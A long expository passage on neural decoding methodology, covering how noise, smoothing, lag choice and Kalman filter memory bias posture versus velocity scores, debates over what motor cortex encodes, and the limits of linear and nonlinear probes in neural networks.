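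Smoothing removes much of the noise. Okorokova and colleagues averaged the angles over 50 milliseconds before calculating velocity. In the example, this cuts the velocity error to 14 degrees per second and raises the limit to 0.95. Goodman used a running median over 83 milliseconds, then a filter that suppressed frequencies above 6 Hz.

But smoothing also removes fast movement, which makes up a larger share of velocity than of posture. Suppose a movement combines a 1 Hz swing with a 3 Hz swing a third as large. The 3 Hz swing makes up 10% of the variance in posture but, because it is three times as fast, half of the variance in velocity. A decoder that misses the 3 Hz swing therefore loses much more of the velocity than of the posture.

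This matters for real recordings because decoders tend to miss fast movement. When Paninski and colleagues reconstructed hand position from 3 to 19 motor-cortex neurons with a linear decoder, the reconstruction captured essentially none of the movement above about 0.5 Hz, although the monkeys followed the target at higher frequencies. The target's position changed mostly at low frequencies, while its velocity was spread almost evenly over the range used. *Assessing Movement Factors in Upper Limb Kinematics Decoding from EEG Signals* decoded arm movement from electrical activity at the scalp and also found higher scores when participants moved more slowly. It raises the possibility that the correlation measure itself produced part of the gain.

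Researchers also smooth firing rates, which can by itself produce a gap between the scores for posture and velocity. Smoothing with a bell-shaped window whose standard deviation is 100 milliseconds keeps 82% of a 1 Hz signal's amplitude but only 17% of a 3 Hz signal's. If one noiseless population carried the posture of the mixed 1 Hz and 3 Hz movement and another carried its velocity, a one-sample decoder would score 0.94 for posture and 0.70 for velocity after this smoothing.

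The two versions of the grasping paper allow a rough check on this. The earlier version smoothed firing rates with a window 100 milliseconds wide, and the published one used a kernel with a standard deviation of 15 milliseconds, which would leave 96% of a 3 Hz signal. Posture scored higher in both versions, so heavy smoothing is unlikely to explain why it did.

### The choice of lag

Motor-cortex activity usually precedes movement, so the researcher has to choose an offset between the two. In the sine example, shifting posture by a quarter of a cycle turns it into velocity. At 1 Hz, posture 250 milliseconds later predicts the present velocity with an R² of 0.91. A decoder restricted to one lag to prevent this conversion can therefore still make it if the researcher is free to choose the lag. Natural movements mix many frequencies, so no single offset is a quarter-cycle for all of them, and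 the conversion is partial.

In recordings by Paninski and colleagues, one typical neuron signalled rightward velocity about 100 milliseconds ahead. It also appeared to prefer positions on the left at one extreme of the lags tested and positions on the right at the other, because a hand moving right has come from the left and is heading further right. Position and velocity tuning were related in this way for about half of the neurons. For the rest, the preferred directions for position and velocity were largely unrelated, which suggests a separate position signal.

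A poorly chosen lag can also lower a score. If the lag is off by 50 milliseconds, a decoder keeps 90% of its R² for a 1 Hz signal but only 35% for a 3 Hz signal, so a timing error usually lowers the score for velocity more than the score for posture. The best lag can also differ between the two. In *Motor cortical representation of position and velocity during reaching* (2007), Wang and colleagues' study of 978 neurons, decoded velocity led the hand's actual velocity by 122 milliseconds, while decoded position led actual position by 81 milliseconds.

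Okorokova and colleagues avoid part of this problem by choosing separate offsets for posture and velocity. This gives velocity the best chance of a high score, including any help from a posture signal at a convenient lag, which makes posture's advantage somewhat harder to dismiss. Posture also scored higher in the earlier version of the paper, which used an offset of 150 milliseconds for both.

### The Kalman filter's memory

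The Kalman filter used to obtain the grasping scores averages a prediction from its previous estimate with the current neural evidence, giving more weight to the more reliable one. The more slowly a quantity changes, the more reliable the prediction is and the more past activity the filter can use.

A one-variable filter shows how large the effect can be. Let two quantities each have a variance of 1, and let the neural activity provide a reading of each with a noise variance of 1. A single reading gives an R² of 0.5 for both. The slow quantity has a correlation of 0.99 between one step and the next, and the fast one a correlation of 0.8. If a is that correlation, P the variance of the filter's error once it has settled, and M the error variance of the prediction before the new reading arrives, then

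M = a²P + (1 − a²)

P = M ÷ (M + 1)

Solving these gives P = 0.12 for the slow quantity and 0.375 for the fast one. The filter's R² is 1 − P, so it scores 0.88 for the slow quantity and about 0.63 for the fast one, although the activity was equally informative about both at every moment. When estimating the slow quantity, the filter gives a reading from five steps ago half the weight of the newest reading, compared with 3% for the fast quantity.

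In the hand data, Goodman found that posture, measured as joint angles, stays correlated with its own past for longer than joint velocity does. A Kalman filter could therefore decode posture more accurately than velocity even if the neurons carried equally good information about both at each moment.

The filter's memory can also work as a crude integrator. Suppose the activity carries velocity, and velocity is correlated with posture at the chosen lag, as can happen when every grasp starts from a similar hand shape. The filter can then turn some of the velocity signal into an estimate of posture by accumulating past readings. The one-variable filter cannot turn posture into velocity, because that requires subtracting earlier activity from later activity, and with its input restricted to one lag, it can only add.

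The shifted-spike control shows that neither the smoothness of joint movement nor a trial's overall firing rate was enough to explain the filter's scores, since shifting the spikes left both unchanged. In the one-variable example, though, both quantities would pass this control, because their scores of 0.88 and 0.63 fall to zero without informative readings. The control therefore establishes that the neurons contributed to each score, but not whether the filter amplified their contribution more for posture.

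A decoder with no memory would remove this bias. In the main text, however, Okorokova and colleagues compare posture with velocity using only the Kalman filter, although they tried eight other decoders.

### Predicting the same spikes

Encoding models avoid the problem of different totals because posture and velocity are both used to predict the same spikes, so the spikes' randomness limits both scores equally. A model that includes both quantities also shows how much they overlap. The neuron in the earlier example scored 0.20 with posture alone, 0.12 with velocity alone and 0.22 with both, so 0.10 of the combined score could be attributed to either quantity.

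Goodman's unique shares leave out the overlap between posture and velocity. A Shapley decomposition includes it by averaging what each quantity adds to the model over every order in which the quantities can be entered. For two quantities, this splits the overlap equally, so posture gets 0.15 and velocity 0.07. *Neurons in human motor thalamus encode reach kinematics and positional errors* applied this method to a regression that included position, velocity, speed and several measures of acceleration. Position and velocity contributed most, but in the 71 of 138 units with a significant fit, the whole regression explained an average of only 8.6% of the variance. A quantity can therefore have the largest share of the explained variance even when the model leaves most of a neuron's activity unexplained.

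A decoding study can make a similar correction with a suitable baseline. In *Deciphering hippocampal place codes in weak theta rhythms*, rats tended to face different ways in different parts of an open field, so a decoder might infer orientation from position. The paper compared its decoder with a model that guessed orientation from the decoded position alone. The grasping comparison had no such baseline, but it could have predicted velocity from decoded posture, and posture from decoded velocity, and counted only the improvement over those predictions.

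Encoding models share some weaknesses with decoders. Tracking noise lowers a noisily measured predictor's score by the same factor as it lowers the limit on decoding, so velocity remains at a disadvantage. Goodman's combined model also applied one lag to both quantities. If a neuron followed posture and velocity at different delays, the model would tend to fit the delay of the stronger signal and understate the other. Goodman also describes drawing the training data from samples across all trials, whereas Okorokova and colleagues held out whole trials. If neighbouring samples ended up in both the training and test data, slowly changing predictors such as posture would have benefited most.

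Scores also depend on the form of the model. *Hand position fields of neurons in the premotor cortex of macaques* reports that, during natural reaching, many neurons fired most around a preferred location. A bell-shaped function of hand position had an average R² of 0.80, compared with 0.52 for a linear function, so a linear model would have considerably understated how closely firing was related to position. The problem may be smaller in the primary motor cortex, where Paninski and colleagues found that a bell-shaped function fit better than a linear one for only 5 of 113 neurons.

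Both kinds of model also assume that a neuron follows the state of the limb at one moment. *Encoding of Movement Fragments in the Motor Cortex* (Hatsopoulos, Xu and Amit, 2007) found that single neurons encode trajectories over time. If that is right, neither posture nor velocity is the right category for such a neuron. For the hand, however, Goodman found that models with several lags fit only slightly better, so one moment seems to capture most of what this type of model can explain.

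### Noise ceilings and time scales

A noise ceiling is the highest score a decoder could be expected to reach given the noise in the measurements. A researcher could estimate it for posture and velocity by tracking the same movements with two independent sets of cameras. If the two sets' errors are unrelated, the correlation between their measurements of a quantity equals the highest R² that a decoder could reach for it. Dividing each score by its ceiling would correct for the extra tracking noise in velocity. Neither hand study reports this correction.

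Matching time scales means comparing posture and velocity over the same range of frequencies, so that memory and smoothing affect them similarly. Neither hand study did this either. If the range is very narrow, the movement resembles a sine wave, and a quarter-cycle lag makes posture and velocity interchangeable. The range therefore has to be wide enough to distinguish the two signals even when one is shifted in time.

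Expressing both scores in a common unit, such as bits, helps only to a limited extent. Paninski and colleagues used mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing a neuron's activity reduces uncertainty about a quantity. The median neuron carried 0.0011 bits about velocity and 0.0010 about position in 5 milliseconds. But for a single quantity with bell-shaped distributions, the information is −½ log₂(1 − R²), so anything that changes R² also changes the number of bits. An R² of 0.91 corresponds to 1.73 bits, and an R² of 0.33 to 0.29 bits.

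### Movements that separate posture from velocity

The most direct way to tell position and velocity apart is to change how the animal moves. A task can have the animal hold different postures, which keeps velocity at zero, or pass through the same posture at different speeds and in opposite directions. Paninski and colleagues cite an experiment by Kettner and colleagues (1988) that used held postures, in which 64% of neurons in the arm area of the motor cortex were linearly related to the position of the stationary hand. Velocity cannot explain that relationship, but the muscle activity needed to hold the arm in place might.

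The random tracking task of Paninski and colleagues separates hand position from hand velocity. They generated the horizontal and vertical parts of each target path independently and showed each path only once. Wang and colleagues designed a reaching task to weaken the correlation between position and velocity. They found that single neurons combine the two additively and that the weight of each changes during a reach, so these neurons have no fixed preference that a single score could capture.

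Neither hand study used a task that separated posture from velocity this thoroughly. The 35 objects produced many hand shapes, but the monkeys approached each object in a consistent way. The analysis stopped before contact, which kept touch and grip force out of the data but also excluded the period when the hand held its final shapes. In the passive sessions, the experimenter moved one joint at a time, which loosened the usual links between joints but did not control speed and posture independently. Goodman suggests using a robotic exoskeleton to match active and passive movements. The same device could move a monkey's fingers through the same postures at different speeds.

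Some evidence from live control suggests that decoders of finger movement may need both position and velocity. *Cortical Decoding of Individual Finger Group Motions Using ReFIT Kalman Filter* tested filters that related neural activity to finger position, velocity or both. Neither quantity alone gave satisfactory control in either subject, so the researchers continued with the combined model.

### How much of the objection the hand studies meet

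Restricting the decoder's input to one lag answers part of this criticism of the hand studies, because it removes the easiest way of converting posture into velocity. In the sine example, a one-sample decoder at the correct lag scores 0.91 for posture and zero for velocity, which is the right result for that signal. With this restriction, a large enough gap between the scores would be hard to attribute to noise or smoothing. But a moderate gap, such as 0.45 against 0.35, could have any of several causes.

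The objection applies less to Goodman's single-neuron models, which compare posture and velocity on the same spikes and don't use a Kalman filter. Velocity also did better than posture in these models during reaching, which counts against a general bias towards slow quantities. The neurons' firing therefore plausibly did vary more with posture than with velocity during these grasps. A bias that depends on the movement is still possible, because the reaches and grasps differed in speed, duration and periods of rest.

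The decoder scores are much weaker evidence, because Okorokova and colleagues compared their results for the hand with published results for the arm, which came from other decoders and other tasks. A simple test would be to run their filter on the reaching data that Goodman used. If the filter recovered the arm's position better than its velocity, the advantage of posture over velocity in grasping would seem to come from the filter.

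## Quantities that are decodable because they vary with others

Even if a fair comparison showed that a population's activity varies with hand velocity, the neurons might encode something else that changes along with velocity. When a monkey reaches, its hand direction, joint angles, muscle lengths and muscle commands all change together. A decoder trained to predict any one of these will therefore have some success even if the neurons encode another. Researchers have argued about which of them the motor cortex encodes since they first decoded movement direction from a population of neurons.

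### The population vector

In 1986, Georgopoulos and colleagues described the method for reaches in three dimensions. Monkeys pressed a button in front of them and then one of eight others, each 12.5 cm away in a different direction. Of the 282 neurons recorded, 224 showed cosine tuning, meaning that their firing fitted the cosine equation described earlier, without the speed term. Each of these cells had a baseline rate, b, and fired up to k spikes per second above or below it, depending on the angle between the movement and the cell's preferred direction. A single cell cannot specify a direction, because it fires at the same rate for every movement at the same angle to its preferred direction.

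To combine the cells, the experimenter subtracts each cell's b from its firing rate and draws an arrow of that length along the cell's preferred direction. If the difference is negative, the arrow points the opposite way. The sum of all the arrows is the population vector.

As an example, four cells prefer right, up, left and down, and each has b and k equal to 10. For a movement 30° above rightward, their rates differ from b by 8.7, 5, −8.7 and −5. The negative differences reverse the arrows of the left and down cells, so the right and left cells' arrows both point right, and the up and down cells' arrows both point up. The arrows add up to 17.3 to the right and 10 up, which is an arrow at 30°.

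In the recordings, the true direction of movement generally fell within a 95% confidence cone around the population vector. In related two-dimensional tasks, the vector also pointed in the direction of the upcoming movement while the monkey waited up to three seconds for permission to start.

The method needs evenly spread preferred directions. Without the cell that prefers down, the example gives 17.3 to the right and 5 up, an arrow at 16°. In *Where Does the Population Vector of Motor Cortical Cells Point during Reaching Movements?*, Baraduc, Guigon and Burnod (1998) warn that the vector gives only a rough estimate of direction and velocity and may not reflect them at all.

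The arithmetic above works for any neurons with cosine tuning and evenly spread preferred directions, whatever causes the tuning. *Coding of movement in the motor cortex* (Georgopoulos and Carpenter, 2015) nevertheless treats the control of prosthetic arms by decoded activity as a decisive test of hypotheses about how the cortex codes movement.

### Cosine tuning from muscle lengths

Mussa-Ivaldi proposed a different cause for this tuning in 1988. *Kinematic Coordinates in Which Motor Cortical Cells Encode Movement Direction* (Ajemian, Bullock and Grossberg, 1998) describes his result that a cell controlling how fast several muscles change length would show the same tuning to the direction in which the hand moves.

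The simplest case is a muscle that only bends the elbow, in an arm that moves in a horizontal plane. The muscle's length depends on the elbow angle, which in turn depends only on the distance between hand and shoulder. The muscle therefore shortens fastest when the hand moves straight towards the shoulder. Suppose it then shortens by 0.1 cm for each centimetre the hand moves. If the hand moves at 20 cm/s, the muscle shortens at 2 cm/s for movement straight towards the shoulder, at 1 cm/s for movement 60° away from that line, and not at all for movement at right angles to it. These values follow a cosine:

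shortening rate = 0.1 × speed × cos(angle between the movement and the line to the shoulder)

Other muscles shorten fastest for other directions of hand movement. The same kind of equation holds for them, with a different direction and constant, because over a short distance any muscle's length changes almost in proportion to the displacement of the hand. Adding several such cosines gives another cosine, so a neuron whose firing rises with a weighted sum of shortening rates will have a preferred direction of hand movement, even though its inputs concern only muscles.

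If the preferred directions of many such neurons are evenly spread, their population vector will point along the movement. The population then encodes direction in the two weaker senses, because its activity depends on direction and a weighted sum of that activity recovers the direction. This does not show that the neurons convey direction to the spinal cord.

The two accounts make different predictions when the arm changes posture. A neuron whose activity follows direction in space should keep the same preferred direction wherever the hand is. If its activity instead follows the elbow muscle, its preferred direction is towards the shoulder, and so rotates by 45° when the hand starts 45° further round the shoulder. Ajemian and colleagues calculated the rotations expected if preferred directions were fixed in space, relative to the line from shoulder to hand, or in joint angles. They compared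 these with Hocherman and Wise's recordings from monkeys making curved movements, and joint angles explained the responses best. Because they compared only three possibilities, the result is stronger evidence against directions fixed in space than for directions fixed in joint angles.

### Commands to muscles that resemble velocity signals

In 2000, Todorov proposed a model in which motor-cortex neurons simply activate groups of muscles. Muscle activity produces force, and force should follow acceleration, so it seemed a problem for such a view that the cells follow velocity. Todorov answered that a muscle's force also depends on its length and on how fast it is shortening. For the same activation, a shortening muscle pulls less hard, so the cortex has to send extra activation that grows with velocity. In simplified form:

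cortical signal = external force + mass × acceleration + damping × velocity + stiffness × position

The signal comes 100 milliseconds before the movement. Position is the hand's displacement from the centre of the workspace. Todorov used a mass of 1 kg, damping of 10 newton-seconds per metre and stiffness of 50 newtons per metre, which roughly fit a human arm.

During a smooth 10 cm reach lasting half a second, the velocity term for a muscle that pulls in the direction of movement peaks at about 3.8 newtons. The acceleration and position terms are smaller, reaching 1.2 and 2.5 newtons, because Todorov divides them equally between the muscles that pull with the movement and those that oppose it. The activity of the neurons that drive the muscle therefore roughly follows hand speed. When a monkey pushes against a fixed handle, only the force term changes, so the same neurons appear to encode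 force.

Which term is largest also depends on speed. If the reach took a full second, the velocity term would peak at 1.9 newtons and the position term, still 2.5 newtons, would be the largest. The same neuron would then look like a position neuron. Differences in speed and mechanics could in principle produce a contrast between arm and hand like the one found during grasping, even if the neurons drive muscles in both cases. Todorov modelled only the arm, so this remains a possibility.

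Todorov also tested the method Ashe and Georgopoulos had used to classify 290 motor-cortex cells. They had labelled each cell by whichever of target direction, velocity, position and acceleration best predicted its firing, and target direction was the best predictor for 47%. Todorov simulated cells whose firing depended only on mixtures of position, velocity and acceleration, and the same analysis labelled 43% of them as direction cells. Direction is correlated with all three quantities, so a mixture of them can resemble direction more closely than it resembles any one of them.

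Two letters objected. In the first, Georgopoulos and Ashe responded to a suggestion that the direction cells were an artefact of taking the square root of the firing rates. They repeated their analysis without the square root, and the share of direction cells fell only from 47% to 43%. Todorov replied that the similarity of these results does not measure the method's bias, because nobody knows the correct percentages for real neurons. For his simulated cells the correct figure was zero, and even without the square root the method labelled 26% of them as direction cells.

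In the second letter, Moran and Schwartz defended a finding about monkeys that drew spirals. The population vector had led the hand by about 100 milliseconds on tight curves and about 30 on gentle ones, which suggested that the cortex's role changes with curvature. Todorov had reproduced this pattern with a fixed delay. This was possible because a vector that mixes position, velocity and acceleration turns ahead of the hand on some curves and behind it on others. Moran and Schwartz objected that the muscles in his model act as springs even when inactive, so a relaxed arm would float at chest height. They also pointed out that his result depends entirely on the stiffness term. In Todorov's equation, the lead rises from −9 to 155 milliseconds as the radius of a circular movement shrinks from 4 cm to 1 cm, but without stiffness it falls from 193 to 173 milliseconds.

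Todorov answered that real muscles have stiffness, so there is no reason to leave it out. He then repeated the simulation with a detailed muscle model in which stiffness depends on activation, and found a similar relationship across a wide range of settings.

This reply answers most of the complaint about realism. But the model does not easily explain the waiting period before a movement, when motor-cortex neurons are active and the muscles are not. Todorov had to assume that the spinal cord blocks the commands during that time. Scott, who commented on both the model and the letters, concluded that Todorov had offered another interpretation of the recordings but had not disproved that neurons also carry signals about the hand.

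### Tasks that separate the candidates

*Muscle and Movement Representations in the Primary Motor Cortex* (Kakei, Hoffman and Strick, 1999) describes a monkey trained on a wrist task that separated muscle activity, direction at the wrist joint and direction in space. Of 88 neurons, 28 varied their activity as muscles did, and 44 varied theirs with direction in space. This is the best evidence here against the idea that every apparent direction signal is a muscle signal.

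Todorov partly answered this by pointing out that most of the neurons that kept their preferred direction in space changed their overall firing rate with forearm posture. Suppose that one such cell prefers right, another prefers up, and both drive a muscle equally. The muscle then receives its strongest command for movement at 45°. If turning the forearm cuts the second cell's response to 27% of what it was, the strongest command comes at 15°. The muscle's preferred direction has rotated, although neither cell's has. So these neurons may still help control muscles, even though their own activity is not muscle-like.

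Chowdhury, Glaser and Miller (2020), in *Area 2 of primary somatosensory cortex encodes kinematics of the whole arm*, took a similar approach to an area that receives signals about the limb's position. In a small centre-out task, hand and elbow movements are so highly correlated that models based on the hand alone and on the whole arm make nearly the same predictions. They therefore had monkeys reach to random targets in two regions, one near the body and one further away on the other side, which changed the relation between hand and elbow. The whole-arm model then predicted firing significantly better for 238 of 288 neurons, and the hand-only model did so for none.

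The whole-arm model was also better at predicting how preferred directions would shift between the regions, with an average score of 0.75 against the hand-only model's 0.57. That is still fairly high for a model that lacks half of the relevant information, and the hand-only model might have seemed adequate if only one region had been tested. Adding the elbow's position and velocity worked about as well as using seven joint angles or muscle lengths, so the experiment does not show which of these the neurons follow.

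### Decoding binary numbers from decimal digits

The same problem arises in brain imaging. In 2016, Fernandino and colleagues predicted brain responses to new words from ratings of how strongly each word relates to colour, motion, sound, shape and action. They suggested that the areas involved encode these attributes. Critics of this kind of inference built a simulation with a known code that did not consist of the features in the model.

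In one study, researchers wrote each number from 0 to 99,999 in binary, as 17 zeros and ones that stood in for the activity of 17 small volumes of brain tissue. Using 90% of the numbers, they fitted a linear model that predicted each binary digit from the features, which were the number's five decimal digits. For each of the remaining 10,000 numbers, they compared the predicted binary pattern with all the actual ones. On average, the correct pattern was closer to the prediction than 70% of the others, where chance would be 50%.

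The first binary digit accounts for some of this success. It is 1 for numbers of at least 65,536, so the first decimal digit nearly determines it. Binary and decimal notation represent the same quantities, and a systematic relation between them is enough for prediction, even though nothing in the binary pattern corresponds to a decimal digit.

The simulation was only modestly successful. Typically, about 3,000 wrong patterns were closer to the prediction than the right one, so the simulation does not show that an unrelated format could produce a very high score. But the 61% accuracy that Fernandino and colleagues reported was also modest. The binary pattern contains all the information in the decimal digits, so it encodes them in the weakest sense, but the prediction cannot show what format that information is in.

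### Orderly tuning from random connections

A neuron's firing may vary smoothly with a quantity without any wiring specific to that quantity. Lalazar, Abbott and Vaadia (2016), in *Tuning Curves for Arm Posture Control in Motor Cortex Are Consistent with Random Connectivity*, recorded from monkeys that held their hand at 27 positions, with the forearm turned one way or the other. As in earlier experiments with held postures, a linear function of hand position fitted many of the 411 neurons that responded to arm posture, with a median R² of 0.52. Simulated linear neurons with the same noise reached about 0.75, so noise alone did not explain the poorer fit of the real neurons. Many cells fired at very different rates for neighbouring positions, with no apparent pattern.

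Lalazar and colleagues then built a network whose input units each responded most to one target position and less to targets further away. Each model motor-cortex neuron received input from a random 10% of these units through random weights, and fired if the total exceeded a threshold. Many model neurons had a strong linear component because the input units responded smoothly. Even with random weights, a sum of broad, overlapping bumps often looks like a slope over a limited space.

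When they extended the model by letting the widths and thresholds vary, the linear fit had a mean R² of 0.49, compared with 0.50 in the recordings. That match is weak evidence, because they had chosen the widths to produce it. A better test is the correlation between a neuron's responses for the two forearm rotations, which they did not adjust the model to fit. It averaged 0.51 in the model and 0.48 in the recordings.

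A decoder could also predict muscle activity from the network, with a median correlation of 0.82 between predicted and actual activity, compared with 0.81 for the real neurons. In the recordings, the linear part of the responses alone gave 0.73 and the irregular part alone gave 0.62. A researcher looking for position tuning would treat the irregular part as a poor fit, yet it carries information about the muscles.

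The model undermines the inference that a neuron with an orderly tuning curve has connections organised to encode position. It does not prove that the connections in the motor cortex are random. The position signal is also real, since the input units respond to position by design and pass that information on.

### Reading the decoder's weights

Looking at a decoder's weights may not resolve such questions, because a neuron that carries no information about the quantity can still receive weight, as in the earlier example of two neurons with shared noise. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014) examines this problem for brain recordings in general. A misleading weight could cause harm, for example if a surgeon used it to decide which tissue to remove.

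The uninformative channel can even receive the largest weight. Let channel 1 record a signal plus noise, and let channel 2 record only the same noise:

channel 1 = signal + noise

channel 2 = noise

As in the earlier example, the best decoder subtracts channel 2 from channel 1, so the weights are 1 and −1. If channel 2 picks up the noise at half strength, the decoder has to double channel 2's output before subtracting it, and the weights become 1 and −2. A map of the weights would then make channel 2 look like the main source of the signal, even though channel 2 does not contain it.

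Haufe and colleagues propose correcting a linear decoder's weights by multiplying them by the covariance matrix of the channels. Suppose channel 1 contains the signal plus noise, channel 2 contains only the same noise, and the decoder's weights are 1 and −1. If the signal and noise are independent, with variances of 1 and 4, then channel 1 has a variance of 5, channel 2 has a variance of 4, and their covariance is 4. The corrected value is 5 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 1 for channel 1 and 4 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 0 for channel 2, so only channel 1 now appears to vary with the signal.

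In simulations based on recordings from the surface of the brain, channels without signal were, in most cases, unlikely to receive misleadingly high weights. The correction also does not solve the main problem of confounds. If hand direction and muscle activity vary together, a neuron that drives muscles will have a high corrected value in a decoder of direction.

### Similar movements, distant neural states

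The arguments so far concern which quantity the neurons follow. In *An emerging view of neural geometry in motor cortex supports high-performance decoding*, Perkins, Amematsro and colleagues (2025) doubt that motor-cortex activity consistently mirrors any such quantity. They studied a monkey that turned a hand pedal forwards or backwards. The neural state is the firing rates of all recorded neurons at one moment, treated as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. The researchers measured the distances between pairs of neural states and between the corresponding movements, scaling each set so that the average distance was 1.

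When two moments had nearly identical pedal positions and velocities (a distance below 0.1), their neural states were between 0.02 and 1.46 apart, so they could differ more than those of an average pair of moments. But when movements were about 2 apart, the neural states were always at least 0.53 apart. Decoding can work here because each neural state goes with one kind of movement, even though one movement may go with several neural states.

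Hidden differences in joint angles are unlikely to explain the distant states. The monkey's shoulder stayed in place and its wrist could barely move, so the position of the pedal nearly fixed the joint angles. Perkins and colleagues also compared random pairs of distances and checked whether the larger neural distance went with the larger behavioural one. It did in 67.3% of cases for pedal movement and 79.2% for muscle activity, compared with 50% by chance. Two halves of the neural data agreed in 99.7% of cases. The neural activity resembled muscle activity more than movement, but much of it resembled neither.

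Their decoder, MINT, stores the sequences of neural states observed in training, together with the behaviour at each moment. It does not assume that any direction in this space reliably correlates with velocity or another movement variable. Given new spikes, it calculates how probable they would be under each stored state, then interpolates between the best-matching state and the best match from a different sequence. It applies the same interpolation to the two stored behaviours. Any variable recorded at the same time can be stored, so MINT can return position, velocity or muscle length without retraining.

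Perkins and colleagues tested MINT on four sets of recordings with 15 groups of variables. It beat the two standard linear decoders, the Kalman and Wiener filters, on every group where those filters were tested. It scored best of all methods, including two neural networks, on 11 of the 15 groups, and came within 0.004 of the best R² on three others. It fell further short only on velocity in a task with random targets, where the monkey never repeated a movement and the stored sequences were harder to estimate.

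These results are evidence that MINT's assumptions about the structure of the activity suit the data, but weaker evidence that the assumptions are true, since the neural networks did almost as well without them. A high score for velocity does not support the claim that the neurons encode velocity, because MINT looks up the velocity that accompanied similar activity in training.

In a simulated network, the output was the activity of one shoulder muscle, computed as a weighted sum of the spikes of 1,200 neurons. A linear decoder has the same form, and with all the neurons it reached an R² of 0.982, slightly above the 0.968 of the decoder MINT. With only 5% of the neurons, which is closer to a real experiment, the linear decoder fell to 0.773 while MINT stayed at 0.967. The output accounted for only about 2% of the variance in the network's activity, and MINT could use the rest. When few neurons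 are available, the decoder that predicts best may therefore resemble the true mapping less than one that predicts worse.

Cases where decoding failed give more direct evidence about the code. Forward and backward cycling include the same hand velocities, so if a fixed combination of neurons followed velocity, a decoder trained on one direction should work on the other. None of the decoders did, and most R² values were near zero or negative. In another task, a monkey pushed on a fixed handle, and decoders were trained on steadily rising and falling forces that covered the full range. Both MINT and a Wiener filter still worked when the force rose and fell once every four seconds, but they did poorly when it did so three times per second. In both tasks, a relation between activity and behaviour that allowed accurate decoding under one set of conditions did not hold under another.

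## Linear and nonlinear decoders

MINT and the Kalman filter received the same spikes, so the gap between their scores comes from how well each decoder extracts information, not from how much information the spikes contain. A good score can mean that the activity holds the target in a form that is easy to read, or that the decoder did most of the computation needed to recover it. Researchers who study artificial networks have tried to distinguish these cases by limiting the decoder, giving it meaningless targets, and penalizing its complexity.

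### What an unlimited decoder could recover

Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another, regardless of format. It is built from entropy, which is the uncertainty about a quantity in bits:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of zero. If X is the activity of a population and Y is the target, mutual information is the amount by which knowing the activity lowers the entropy of the target:

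I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

In the earlier example of a camera in thick fog, the pixels shift the odds between Alice and Bob from 50:50 to 55:45. That lowers the entropy from 1 bit to 0.993 bits, so the mutual information is 0.007 bits.

The data-processing inequality is a theorem about what happens to this quantity when a system computes something from X. For any function t,

I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

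Each layer of a network is a function of the input, so it can't contain more information about the target than the input does. A layer that preserves the input completely contains the same amount. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) illustrate this with encryption in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. An encrypted message has as much mutual information with its subject as the plain text does, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it.

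Mutual information is a poor measure of what a network has computed. Hewitt and Liang point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) that a strong enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from a layer that preserves its input. The probe, rather than the network, may then be computing the answer.

### Exclusive-or

Suppose a population has two units, a and b, each either on (1) or off (0), and the four combinations are equally common. The target is the exclusive-or of a and b, which is 1 if exactly one unit is on and 0 otherwise.

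A linear decoder cannot get all four cases right. With both units off, the weighted sum is zero and the answer should be 0, so the threshold must be at least zero. With only a on, the answer should be 1, so a's weight must exceed the threshold, and so must b's for the same reason. The sum of the two weights then also exceeds the threshold, so the decoder wrongly answers 1 when both units are on.

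Trained in the usual way, the decoder does no better than chance. The target is 1 half the time whether a is on or off, and the same is true of b, so the best weights are zero and the decoder gives a probability of 50% every time. (Someone who chose the weights by hand could get three of the four cases right.)

A network with two hidden units solves the problem perfectly. One hidden unit computes a − b and the other b − a, and each outputs zero if its result is negative. The sum of their outputs is 1 when exactly one of a and b is on, and 0 otherwise. If the four input combinations are equally likely, the two units together contain the full 1 bit of information about the target, although each contains only about 0.31 bits on its own.

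It would be odd to conclude that the two units encode exclusive-or, because the network computed it. If the network's success were enough to show that they do, they would also encode every other function of their activity. Ten on-off units have 1,024 possible states, so an unlimited decoder could perfectly recover 2¹⁰²⁴ yes-or-no quantities from them. A linear decoder with a threshold could recover at most 2¹⁰⁰ of these. Success with a linear decoder therefore rules out far more possibilities than success with an unlimited one, although 2¹⁰⁰ is still a huge number.

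If the population gains a third unit, c, that is on only when a and b are both on, then a + b − 2c equals the target in all four cases. Because c depends entirely on a and b, it adds no information, but it lets a linear decoder read the target. Earlier layers of a network can compute features like c, which is how linear probes come to do better at later layers.

### The argument over linear probes

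The main reason to use linear probes is that each unit in a network starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, as a linear probe does. If a layer holds a feature in linear form, every unit in the next layer can use it in one step, and each can combine it with different other features. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, suggest this as a possible reason why networks develop linear codes. A linear probe's success indicates that the rest of the network can use the feature with little further computation. It also makes it less likely that the probe computed the feature itself.

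However, networks also compute nonlinearly. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain blocks with one hidden layer, the same design as many nonlinear probes. Such a block could extract exclusive-or from a and b, as the small network above did. A linear probe can therefore miss information that the network can use.

It can also be misleading about a whole representation. *DIRECTPROBE* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) sorted word representations from five language models into clusters, each containing a single part of speech and not overlapping with clusters of other parts of speech. Four of the models needed only 17 clusters, one for each part of speech, which means that flat boundaries could separate the labels. RoBERTa-large needed 1,487, but a linear classifier still fitted 99.97% of its training examples. A few words in awkward places can greatly increase the number of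 clusters without much effect on a linear probe's score.

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that neural networks represent features as directions in their activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, which covers all features, from a weak one, which covers only some, and lists several counterexamples to the strong version. The language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle. Other models arrange numbers in a spiral, and a recurrent network used concentric layers to store the positions of items in a sequence.

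How well a linear decoder reads points on a circle depends on the target. Suppose the seven days lie evenly around a circle in two dimensions. A linear classifier with one output per day can identify all seven, because each day lies furthest out in its own direction. But if the target is the day's number, from 1 for Monday to 7 for Sunday, the best weighted sum of the coordinates has an R² of only 0.66, because it cannot follow the jump from 7 to 1 between neighbouring points. A low score for the number would therefore be weak evidence about whether the day is easy to decode. Concentric layers are harder for a linear decoder, since a point in the inner layer lies between two opposite points in the outer one.

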